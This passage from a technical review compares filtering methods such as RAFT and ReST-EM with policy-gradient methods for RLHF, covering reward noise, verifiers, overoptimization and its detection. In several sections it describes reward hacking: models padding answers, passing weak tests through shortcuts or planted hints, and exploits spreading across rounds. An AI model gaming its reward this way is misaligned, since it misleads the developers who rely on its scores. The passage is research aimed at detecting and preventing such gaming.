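The noise levels also differed. Dong's team used a standard deviation of 1 throughout, while *Back to Basics* used 1, 3 and 5. Besides the test described earlier, which added noise to the scores for a random fifth of the prompts, Dong's team tried adding noise to the scores of all answers and, separately, to those of a random fifth of individual answers. RAFT with $K = 32$ stayed close to its noise-free result.

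If scores are normally distributed, the starting rewards given earlier for Dong's best of 8 and best of 32 answers (2.48 and 3.43) imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 among answers to the same prompt. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then multiplies the true gain from selection by $1.5/\sqrt{1.5^2+\sigma^2}$. Because the noise is unrelated to the answers, it doesn't change the policy gradient's average update, but it makes individual updates more variable.

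| Noise (standard deviation) | Share of the selection gain that filtering keeps | Variance of policy-gradient weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1.5 times as large |
| 3 | 45% | 5 times as large |
| 5 | 29% | 12 times as large |

When the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, a filter should lose little. At 3 or 5, it mostly selects answers that scored high by chance, while a policy gradient can average out much of the noise over a large batch. *Back to Basics* reports this pattern, with RAFT's reward dropping far more than RLOO's at the two higher noise levels. The paper's reward model had its own scale, but its scores for the trained policies had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the comparison is reasonable.

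Part of the difference between RAFT and RLOO also comes from how they weight answers. With two answers per prompt, RLOO weights them by half the difference between their rewards, so a near tie barely changes the model. RAFT trains on the higher-scoring answer with full weight, even if it scored higher only because of noise.

The disagreement over KL penalties has a similar explanation. *Back to Basics* tested coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with two answers per prompt. At these strengths, RAFT reached a lower reward than RLOO and moved further from the starting policy, even though the penalty is supposed to prevent that movement. RAFT uses the penalty only to rank answers, so it still trains on one of the two when both have drifted too far. RLOO's weights also reflect how much the two answers' penalized rewards differ.

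Dong and colleagues found that stronger penalties kept RAFT closer to its starting policy. They tested coefficients of 0.1 or less and chose among eight answers. *Back to Basics* found no difference in KL divergence between RAFT and RLOO at a coefficient of 0.1, so the two papers' results don't contradict each other.

Neither noise experiment provides much evidence about overoptimization, because both tested random errors that are independent of quality. Averaging can reduce those errors, but it cannot remove a consistent one, such as a reward model's tendency to overrate padding.

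### RAFT against RLOO

*Back to Basics* also has the best-controlled comparison of a filter and a policy gradient. RAFT and RLOO sampled the same number of answers per prompt and trained for the same number of steps, with learning rates chosen from the same three values. Both took two gradient steps per batch, so neither trained on fresher samples. The methods therefore differed mainly in how they weighted the answers.

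GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 1,000 test prompts against reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won on Reddit summaries and on helpful and harmless conversations.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Conversations (Pythia 6.9B) | Conversations (LLaMA-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 2 answers | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
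| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO beat RAFT in every matched comparison, but its average lead shrank from 5.3 points with two answers per prompt to 2.4 with four. RAFT has little to select from with two answers, and Dong and colleagues used 8 to 32. It is unknown whether RLOO would keep its lead with that many. RLOO with two answers per prompt beat RAFT with four in both Pythia settings and trailed it by about one point with LLaMA, so RLOO used its samples more efficiently.

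RAFT beat PPO in all three settings, which agrees with Dong's result. But beating a PPO baseline like this one shows little about policy gradients in general, because PPO also lost to plain REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, which scored 70.7, 37.9 and 55.3. On the LLaMA conversations, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RAFT and RLOO with four answers.

GPT-4's judgements are closer to a gold reward than the reward model's scores are, but they don't show when overoptimization began, because the researchers evaluated only the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The researchers say they didn't study overoptimization, either for RAFT or for their own method.

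### What the experiments held equal

| Comparison | Data | Tuning | Selection pressure | Measure of gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT and PPO, main test | 32 answers per prompt against 1 | both tuned, but PPO trained only adapters | not matched | human ratings on 100 prompts |
| RAFT and PPO, weaker proxies | 16 answers per prompt against 1 | no separate tuning described | not matched | 3-billion-parameter reward model |
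| ReST and PPO | roughly similar | existing PPO setup | not matched | none (BLEU only) |
| RAFT and RLOO | matched | same learning rates tried | similar KL divergence at a weak penalty | GPT-4 |

Only the second comparison tracked a gold reward throughout training for both kinds of method, and it is the least controlled. Newer studies have measured something like a gold reward, but each covers only one kind of method. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plots gold reward against KL divergence over four iterations of PPO, with new preference labels in each iteration and a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

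*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests rejection sampling on film reviews. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate against human-written text rose from 28.4% at $n = 16$ samples to 34.2% at $n = 128$, so it hadn't yet peaked. With a reward model trained adversarially to score more cautiously, the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.2%, so 16 samples gave a higher win rate than 128 did with the ordinary model.

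A fair test would train one model by filtering and another with a well-tuned policy gradient, using the same flawed reward model and the same number of samples, and record gold reward throughout. It would compare them at equal proxy gain as well as equal KL divergence, because Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows different curves against KL divergence for best-of-n and RL. It would also test several cutoffs, because raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 in the four-answer example changed the filter from the safer method to the worse one.

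## Filters that only check whether an answer is correct

A verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, so a developer who uses it as a filter has no cutoff to raise. The selection pressure still differs widely between prompts and changes during a run. It depends on how often the policy's answers to each prompt pass, how many correct answers per prompt the developer keeps, the mix of easy and hard prompts, and the number of rounds.

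### How the pass rate sets the pressure

With a verifier, the share of answers kept for a prompt is the policy's pass rate on that prompt, $p$, so the filtered distribution is $\log(1/p)$ nats from the policy that wrote the answers. This distance is 0.11 nats for a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time and 3.00 nats for one that it solves 5% of the time, which is more than a top-10% cutoff gives.

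Drawing more samples increases this pressure in best-of-n, but not with a correctness filter, where it only adds harder prompts to the training data. A prompt with a 5% pass rate yields no correct answer 81% of the time with 4 samples, 19% with 32 and 4% with 64. Like any fixed cutoff, the filter applies less pressure as the policy learns a prompt.

A prompt's pass rate also determines its share of the training set. Suppose the policy generates 100 answers to an easy prompt and 100 to a hard one, and 90 of the easy prompt's answers pass but only 5 of the hard one's. The developer can keep all the correct answers or cap the number kept per prompt, choosing among them at random.

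| Cap per prompt | Kept, easy prompt | Kept, hard prompt | Hard prompt's share of the training set | Mean pressure per kept answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 5 | 5% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 33% | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 1.55 |

Without a cap, 95% of the fine-tuning answers are for a prompt that the policy has almost mastered. The cap shifts training towards the prompt on which the policy has more room to improve. It doesn't change the target for either prompt, since ten random correct answers come from the same distribution as all 90. But it shrinks the dataset from 95 answers to 15, so a developer who sets a low cap needs more prompts.

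### ReST-EM as expectation-maximization

The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between inferring the hidden part and refitting the model. In Singh and colleagues' version, we know that an answer to prompt $x$ was correct, and the hidden part is which answer it was.

Let $r(x,y)$ be the verifier's mark. The pass rate is the total probability of the correct answers, $p(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$. For any distribution $\nu$ over answers, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on its logarithm:

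$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}[\log r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The expectation step picks the $\nu$ that maximizes the bound for the current policy. Since $\log 0$ is minus infinity, $\nu$ can't include any wrong answers. Among the remaining distributions, the closest to the policy is the policy restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the policy is $\log(1/p)$, so the bound equals $\log p$. Sampling and filtering produce draws from this distribution.

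The maximization step holds $\nu$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the KL term, which amounts to fine-tuning on the correct answers. Because the bound started equal to $\log p$, any increase in the bound raises the log pass rate by at least as much. If both steps were exact, the average log pass rate over the training prompts would never fall.

This derivation weights every prompt equally because $\nu$ sums to one for each prompt. ReST-EM instead minimizes a loss summed over all the kept answers, so without a cap, a prompt with a 90% pass rate would get 18 times the weight of one with a 5% pass rate. To stop easy problems from dominating the data, Singh's team kept at most ten solutions per problem, which also brings the loss closer to the derivation.

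### What more rounds did to held-out scores

The guarantee covers only the training prompts. Singh and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models on new ones. In each round of training, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a coding dataset. The models solved about 5,000 of the maths problems at least once, so about a third of the maths problems added nothing to the training data.

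On maths, the largest model solved 41.0% of test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, so sampling again from an improved policy seems to have helped slightly more than sampling more from the original one. These differences are small and come from single runs. In another test in the paper, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which the researchers attributed to variation in fine-tuning.

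On coding, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered scores on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, even though performance on the training problems kept rising roughly linearly. The researchers suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Overfitting can happen even if the verifier is always correct, because the policy can learn the training problems without getting better at programming.

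The maths gains were largest on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Each correct answer to a problem solved less than 25% of the time puts more optimization pressure on the policy, but these problems yield few correct answers to train on.

### Filtering against GRPO on checkable tasks

With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers all pass or all fail, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. A filter also skips prompts where every answer fails, but it keeps training on prompts where every answer passes.

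Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two methods on competition maths, drawing prompts from a pool of about 860,000. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, used computer-generated counting problems and at most 100 training prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

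| Task and model | Plain filter | Best filter variant | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen 7B (Xiong and colleagues) | 52.3 | 56.1, with PPO-style ratios and clipping | 56.3 |
| Maths, LLaMA 3B (Xiong and colleagues) | 25.9 | 27.6, with PPO-style ratios and clipping | 28.4 |
| Picking programs, 14B (Venkatkrishna and colleagues) | 51.2 | 67.2, with at most 5 correct answers per prompt | 80.5 |
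| Counting, Qwen 4B (Chaudhry) | 66.9 | 70.1, with three rounds | 77.8 |

GRPO wins every row, by anything from 0.2 points to 13.

In the maths experiments, RAFT++, the filter with ratios and clipping, learned faster than GRPO at first. Around iteration 100 its progress slowed noticeably, and GRPO overtook it. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible continuations, had fallen much faster under RAFT++. Xiong and colleagues think this caused the slowdown, because a low-entropy policy rarely produces new lines of reasoning, so the filter has few new ones to select.

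Chance alone can cause some of this narrowing. Suppose a policy uses two equally good methods on a problem, each half of the time, and the developer samples four answers. All four pass, and there is a one-in-eight chance that they all use the same method. A policy that fit those four answers perfectly would never use the other method on that problem again. GRPO would not update the policy on these answers, because all four get the same reward.

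One experiment supports the entropy explanation. Xiong's team raised RAFT++'s upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which allows larger increases in a token's probability. Entropy was more stable, and the LLaMA model did better late in training.

They also found that most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong. A correctness filter already does this, because it keeps only correct answers. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO also does, made little difference.

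**The cap on correct answers.** Venkatkrishna's team sampled 16 answers per prompt. When they trained on all the correct ones, the 14-billion-parameter model overfitted to easy prompts and scored 51.2%, where random choice gives 32.1%. Keeping at most five per prompt raised the score to 67.2%. Ratios and clipping did less, reaching 60.4%. These are single training runs, but 16 points is a lot for a setting that papers often leave out. (The *Aletheia* researchers couldn't tell from an earlier description of RAFT whether it used all the correct answers or only some.)

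With the cap, filtering still scored 13 points below GRPO, and the gap was about 12 points for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Old samples can't explain the gap, because both methods sampled again after every update. Learning from wrong answers probably matters more. At 14 billion parameters, DPO trained on a fixed dataset of right and wrong answers scored 73.9%, higher than the capped filter. At 1.5 billion, however, DPO fell below chance, largely because the model often gave no readable verdict. Filtering is cheaper than GRPO, at about $13 per training step for the largest model compared with $37.

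**Fresh samples and hard prompts.** Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses before training and gave the filter 27 tuning runs, while GRPO used one untuned recipe. The filter sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model in a single round. On 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than the filter. Three rounds of filtering, each with samples from the latest policy, narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. This improvement is suggestive at best, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift its score by up to 2.3 points.

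This filter had no cap. In the mixed-difficulty training set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers. GRPO made most of its gains on hard test problems, where its models scored 41% to 58%, compared with 29% for the base model and 23% to 30% for the models trained on answers filtered once. Chaudhry suggests that a cap might narrow the gap. The *Aletheia* result makes that plausible but also suggests that a good part of the gap would remain.

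Changing the prompts had a smaller effect. Training the filter on mixed prompts instead of easy ones added 3.7 points. Restricting it to prompts with both right and wrong answers didn't help, perhaps because most of the data still came from the easier of those prompts.

Part of what a model learns from a correctness filter may also be formatting. One round of filtering raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but hardly changed accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token. When Chaudhry also ran GRPO with a reward for any finished answer that stated a final result, right or wrong, sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%.

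### Answers that pass for the wrong reason

A verifier checks only a final answer, or a program's behaviour on certain inputs. The developer wants sound reasoning and working code, so the verifier's score is still a proxy reward. A policy can earn that reward by guessing when there are few possible answers, or by reaching the right number through faulty steps. The problem of faulty steps grew substantially when Singh and colleagues tried STaR's method of showing the model the correct answer as a hint. ReST-EM doesn't use such hints.

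Weak tests let wrong programs through. Venkatkrishna's team used only programming problems whose tests rejected more than 90% of known wrong solutions. Even then, a policy that never solves a problem could pass its tests almost 10% of the time.

More elaborate checks can have gaps too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes using policy gradients to train a model whose explanations cite the features behind a decision. One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, a test that is trivial to pass by citing extra features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough. The problem was the verifier, since the same kind of training with an exact reward raised the true score on new cases from 0.73 to 0.87.

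Lucky passes do the most damage on hard prompts. If 2% of unsound attempts pass by luck, luck accounts for 0.2% of the passing answers to the earlier prompt with a 90% pass rate, and 39% of those to the prompt with a 5% pass rate. Capping the passing answers at ten per prompt raises the share of lucky answers in the training set from 2% to 13%. The cap is still often worth having, but it makes the verifier's errors matter more. A developer who uses one should read some of the passing answers to the hardest prompts, and consider dropping prompts whose pass rate is no better than guessing.

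### How a fixed check can still overoptimize

On a single prompt, selection stops once every answer passes. But a shortcut that works on many prompts can keep spreading, because each round brings new problems on which honest attempts sometimes fail. For example, if honest attempts succeed half the time and never improve, while a worthless exploit always passes, each ideal round doubles the odds of the exploit.

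| Rounds completed | Answers using the exploit | Pass rate | Honestly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 18% | 59% | 41% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% | 26% |

Proxy reward rises every round while gold reward falls, even though the verifier's requirements never change. This happens faster on harder problems because the filter removes a larger share of the honest answers.

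In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) planted the correct answer in maths and coding prompts, disguised for instance as a problem ID, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them with RL. They stopped the RL training before the shortcut became dominant, sampled answers to the training prompts, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the model on a subset of these. To measure true accuracy, they counted an answer only if it stayed correct after they replaced the hint with a wrong one. A third task used multiple-choice logic questions, where the shortcut was guessing and the score was ordinary test accuracy.

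| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random correct answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on answers chosen by gradient fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| RL with no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Trained without planted hints | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

A filter that accepts only correct answers can still cause overoptimization. On code, fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers raised accuracy on prompts with hints from 49.5% to 54.6% but lowered true accuracy from 19.6% to 15.9%. On maths, the same filter raised both accuracies.

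The fingerprint method adds a second filter after the correctness check. For each answer, it computes the gradient that would make the answer more likely, using small adapters in five layers of the model, and compresses this gradient into a short vector. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and labels one group as exploits. Of the maths answers this method selected, 88% passed the test with altered hints, compared with 71% for TRACE. TRACE checks how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer.

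The method has to be used early in a training run. Detection got worse once more than about 90% of answers used the shortcut, because the clustering algorithm tends to produce groups of similar size. Two of the three shortcuts were planted, and natural ones may not separate as cleanly.

Having someone read examples may be essential. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the record of a training run can't show which passing answers are truly correct, even if it includes every prompt, answer, mark, probability and gradient. If two possible worlds had the same verifier but differed in which passing answers were truly correct, training would produce the same record in both, because it uses only the verifier's marks. Telling the worlds apart requires outside information, such as a reader's judgement or a test with an altered hint.

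### Averaging out lucky guesses

In *Don't lie to your friends*, Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) changed ReST's filter to avoid training on results that were due to luck. In their method, collaborative self-play, one copy of a model passes a factual question to two other copies, each with its own search tool. Those two can search, answer confidently or hedge. The reward is how well the final answer matches the reference, minus a small penalty for each search.

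An ordinary filter could easily select a guess here. Suppose the model answers from memory in 20 of 32 attempts and is right twice, and in the other 12 it searches and is right nine times. The best-scoring attempt is a lucky guess, because searching lowers the score.

Eisenstein's team instead groups the attempts by their sequence of actions and averages the reward within each group. In the example, guessing averages 0.10 and searching averages 0.75, minus the penalty for searching. The algorithm picks the group with the highest average and, if that average exceeds a cutoff (0.1 in the main experiments), trains on the group's best attempt. Because the cutoff applies to the average, one lucky attempt isn't enough to get a bad strategy into the training set.

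After three rounds, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a medical search tool searched on 23% of biomedical questions, down from 98% for the untrained model, with almost the same answer quality (0.57 against 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1). The main experiments don't include ordinary ReST without the averaging, so they don't show how much of this came from the new filter. The method also needs attempts that share a short list of actions. Written solutions to a maths problem rarely match step for step, so a developer would first need another way to group them.

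## Detecting overoptimization and stopping a run

In ReST, an Improve step continues as long as the policy's average reward on held-out prompts keeps rising. This test shows whether the policy has merely memorized its training examples, but not whether it is overoptimizing, because the same reward model scores the held-out answers. A reward model that overrates padding will overrate it on new prompts too, so the held-out reward rises as the policy pads its answers more.

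Gulcehre and colleagues also used that reward model to choose which checkpoint to keep. This adds a little more selection for the reward model's errors, because among equally good checkpoints, the one it overrates most gets the highest score.

RAFT runs can continue even longer. Dong and colleagues counted a run as converged once its reward had stayed at about the same level for three consecutive rounds. In their test of overoptimization, gold reward had usually begun to fall by about then, so a developer who waits for three flat rounds may make the policy worse in all three.

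Rising proxy reward is not a reason to continue a run, and when it levels off, there is reason to check gold reward immediately and perhaps return to the model from one or two rounds earlier.

### Measuring gold reward every round

The most direct check is to have people compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's answers to the same prompts before the next round begins. A decline appears as a win rate below 50%, but detecting a small decline takes a large sample. With 100 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The margin falls to about 5 points with 400 comparisons and 2.5 with 1,600. A test on 100 prompts, the number Dong's team used, can reveal a large difference between two methods but would often miss a small drop from one round to the next.

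A strong language model can do most of this judging if people check a sample of its verdicts. The developer should not use the same model in the filter, and ideally its training data shouldn't include the comparisons used to train the reward model. If the judge, like the reward model, gives longer answers higher scores, it won't detect padding. The judge becomes another proxy if the developer optimizes against it. Choosing among four or five checkpoints applies little optimization pressure, but the developer should still measure the chosen one on fresh prompts.

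To measure how far the proxy and gold rewards have diverged, the developer needs to put them in the same units. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts the probability that one answer beats another, so the developer can average its predictions over the pairs that the judges saw. If the reward model predicts that the new policy will win 77% of comparisons and the judges prefer the new policy in 64%, the gap is 13 percentage points.

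Some gap between the reward model's scores and the gold reward is normal. Dong and colleagues' reward model was overconfident about clear winners, and selection widens the gap even when the errors are harmless noise. A growing gap means that the scores overstate the improvement, but only a fall in gold reward shows that selection has started to do harm.

### What the kept answers reveal

Statistics on the kept answers take almost no compute, and the developer can calculate them before fine-tuning on those answers. Dong and colleagues detected the spread of emoji and hash signs in RAFT's answers this way, when the diversity of the filtered dataset dropped quickly.

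One such measure is distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. If most answers contain the same few symbols, the same sequences recur and the ratio falls. The researchers fixed this by adding a second filter for such answers, which was easy because RAFT generates all of a round's answers before it trains on any of them. However, the filter handles only a known flaw. The reward model still scores emoji too highly and may have other flaws nobody has found.

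During development, Gulcehre and colleagues found that their reward model scored repeated sentences too highly, by repeating and reordering sentences in translations and checking how the scores changed. A developer can run the same kind of test in every round by taking some kept answers, making changes that shouldn't improve them, such as repeating a sentence or adding a hash sign or a paragraph of filler, and scoring them again. If the scores often rise, the filter is favoring features that don't make answers better.

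Some drift in diversity and length is normal. In RAFT runs with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, diversity on test prompts, measured by distinct-2, ended between 8% below and 5% above the starting policy's value, depending on the sampling temperature. Answers became up to 11% longer in these runs but 12% shorter with PPO, so a developer should watch for changes in both directions. Padding in varied language lengthens answers without necessarily lowering diversity, and a confident false statement may not change either measure.

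The developer can also track the kept share. Under a fixed cutoff, it should rise gradually as the policy improves. If it stays flat, fine-tuning probably isn't working. A sudden jump may mean that the policy has found an easy way to score highly. If the kept share is fixed, the developer can instead track the lowest score among the kept answers.

### Selecting less

The simplest remedy is to set a maximum cutoff in advance. Once most of the policy's answers pass it, further rounds filter out very few. This may sacrifice little proxy reward, since ReST's gains had already shrunk beyond the 90th percentile. But a maximum cutoff doesn't remove exploits that already pass it. As the verifier examples showed, a shortcut that works on many prompts can keep spreading even if the standard for passing never changes.

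Running fewer rounds limits how far selection compounds. The best direct evidence for doing this is that ReST's human raters preferred the results of a single Grow step. But that evidence comes from one kind of task, and if the reward model is accurate, a developer who always stops after one round gives up real improvement.

A developer can also keep original data in the training mix. ReST's human translations offer little protection, because model samples far outnumber them and they have to pass the filter too. Exempting them from the filter would make a large difference at strict cutoffs, because they would make up more of the training set and pull the model back towards human data more strongly. Their share would be 9% if the filter kept ten of the 100 samples for each sentence, and half if it kept only one.

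This works only if the original data are good. If the policy already translates better than the references, training on them limits its improvement. Original data also don't correct the reward model, so the remaining model samples still push the policy towards exploiting the reward model's flaws.

### A KL penalty in the ranking

With RAFT's optional KL penalty, the developer ranks the answers by

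$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose two answers have proxy rewards of 3.0 and 2.6. The current policy is about 3,000 times as likely to produce the first answer as the starting policy was, which is a log-ratio of 8. The second answer has a log-ratio of 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, subtracting $\beta$ times the log-ratio gives adjusted scores of 2.2 and 2.4, so RAFT trains on the second answer. With $\beta = 0.01$, the adjusted scores are 2.92 and 2.58, so RAFT trains on the first, as it would without the penalty.

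In the first round, the current policy is the starting policy, so every log-ratio is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty therefore can't protect against a flaw that the first filter selects for.

Dong and colleagues tested four strengths with eight answers per prompt. Word variety in the table is the proportion of different words in each 100-word passage.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Mean proxy reward | Perplexity | Word variety |
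|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.143 | 3.921 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 2.087 | 3.953 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 2.038 | 3.953 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 2.029 | 3.953 | 0.604 |

The strongest penalty reduced the gain in proxy reward by about 8%. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but hardly changed perplexity or word variety. The experiment didn't measure gold reward, so it doesn't show whether the penalty reduced overoptimization. In PPO, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. If the same is true of filtering, a developer who already measures gold reward each round gains little from the penalty, which also requires running every answer through both models.

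### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

Another approach is to make the score harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. The example below uses invented scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

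| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Exploits one model's flaw | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Exploits a flaw shared by all | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The answer that exploits one model ranks above the sound answer by mean score but below it by both cautious scores. None of the three scores helps when all five models share the flaw.

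To test the scores, Coste's team used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. When the labels were noisy, selecting by the mean led to overoptimization, but selecting by either of the two cautious scores did not. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles' final gold reward was higher than the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

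In PPO, the cautious scores fully prevented overoptimization only after the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

These results apply most directly to a single round of filtering, since best-of-n left the policy unchanged. Flipped labels are also random mistakes, which different models may learn differently. But if annotators consistently prefer longer answers, all five models will probably learn that preference, and their agreement will make the preference look reliable. Still, a developer can use disagreement among the models as a warning sign, even if only one of them does the filtering.

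A pessimistic reward model, such as the adversarially trained one in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), gives a single conservative score instead of combining several scores. It did better than an ordinary reward model in the comparison described earlier, but that comparison didn't show whether it prevents gold reward from falling as selection gets stronger.

### Alternating between rewards

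Repeated selection by one reward narrows the range of outputs. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes choosing at random between two or more rewards for each selection. With two rewards, selection by each one makes its highest-scoring outputs more common, so neither group of outputs displaces the other. The theory assumes that the two groups don't overlap and that outputs outside both become less likely every round.

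The long-run mix then depends on how often the developer uses each reward and how clearly the rewards differ. Suppose the developer uses two rewards equally often, and each reward scores its own group of highest-scoring outputs at least three points above the other reward's group. If the mix settles, each group will make up between about 47% and 53% of it.

An experiment with an image generator used entropy to measure the variety of classes, with 2.30 meaning that all ten were equally common. With one reward, entropy ended at 0.03, so nearly every image belonged to one class. Two rewards used equally often gave 1.10, and five gave 1.69. Splitting two rewards 70–30 instead of equally gave only 0.04, almost as low as using one reward.

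Image quality also improved as the number of rewards rose from two to five. Part of that improvement may reflect the greater variety, because the quality measure compares the generated images with real images from all ten classes. In a test with GPT-2, two rewards favoured different answer lengths, and the model kept a wider range of lengths when those two lengths were further apart.

However, more diverse answers don't necessarily earn a higher gold reward. If one of the two rewards favours an exploit, alternating between them preserves the exploit, possibly in about half of all answers. The method is useful for preserving two goals, such as brevity and detail, but helps little when both rewards are flawed measures of the same goal.

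### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Most of these remedies limit the damage from a flawed reward model, while retraining it can remove the flaws. After a round, the developer collects comparisons of the latest policy's answers and trains the reward model on them. If the policy has started adding hash signs, annotators will prefer answers without them, and the reward model will learn to stop rewarding hash signs.

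Gao and colleagues predict the benefit from their law for RL. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold gain from one reward model is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Now suppose the developer divides the same total distance into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. Each stage covers a distance of $d/k$. If every stage follows the same law, the total gain is

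$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$. This gain comes entirely from the $b$ term, which mostly reflects the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. Retraining doesn't change the loss from selecting ordinary noise, which $a$ captures.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, a single reward model gives a gain of about 5.0 at a distance of 20, which is close to the peak gain. Using four reward models over the same distance would add 6.9 to the gain, more than doubling it.

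The formula assumes that the coefficients $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage, so each new reward model has to be as useful for the current policy as the original was for the starting policy. It also assumes that the distances add across stages, which Gao's team inferred from how KL divergence grew during PPO. They expect the formula to fail when $k$ is too large or the stages are too short.

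It can't hold indefinitely, because it implies that retraining often enough would improve the policy without limit. With $k$ reward models, the peak would occur at $k$ times the distance and give $k$ times the gold gain.

The distance assumption also fits filtering poorly. If two ideal rounds each keep the top 10% of answers, each adds 2.30 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 4.61. Distance is the square root of that divergence, so the second round raises it from 1.52 to 2.15 rather than doubling it to 3.03. The formula gives a reason to retrain, but developers can't use it to predict how much a filtering run will gain.

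### How retraining can fail

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, question whether a retrained reward model stays as useful as the first. They split a reward model's score into true quality plus error. Optimization favours both, so the policy moves towards answers with large positive errors, often in areas the model's data cover poorly. Retraining may correct those errors, but by then the policy is moving into another poorly covered area, a failure they call alignment collapse.

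In one simulation, the best action was a known point in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network that kept learning from the policy's latest actions and their true quality. The policy first improved, then drifted away from the best point.

In the simulation, increasing the network from 32 to 256 units in each hidden layer and training the reward model on all past data largely solved the problem. Training it on only the latest 500 examples didn't reliably help. Each iteration added five examples, so those 500 covered only the last 100 of up to 4,000 iterations. Old exploits plausibly earn high rewards again once the reward model no longer trains on the examples that corrected them.

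Gauthier and colleagues also propose changing how the developer selects answers. Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of $r$ when its true quality is $U$. One training step on that answer, using squared error and a learning rate of $\eta$, changes its score by approximately

$$-\eta\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

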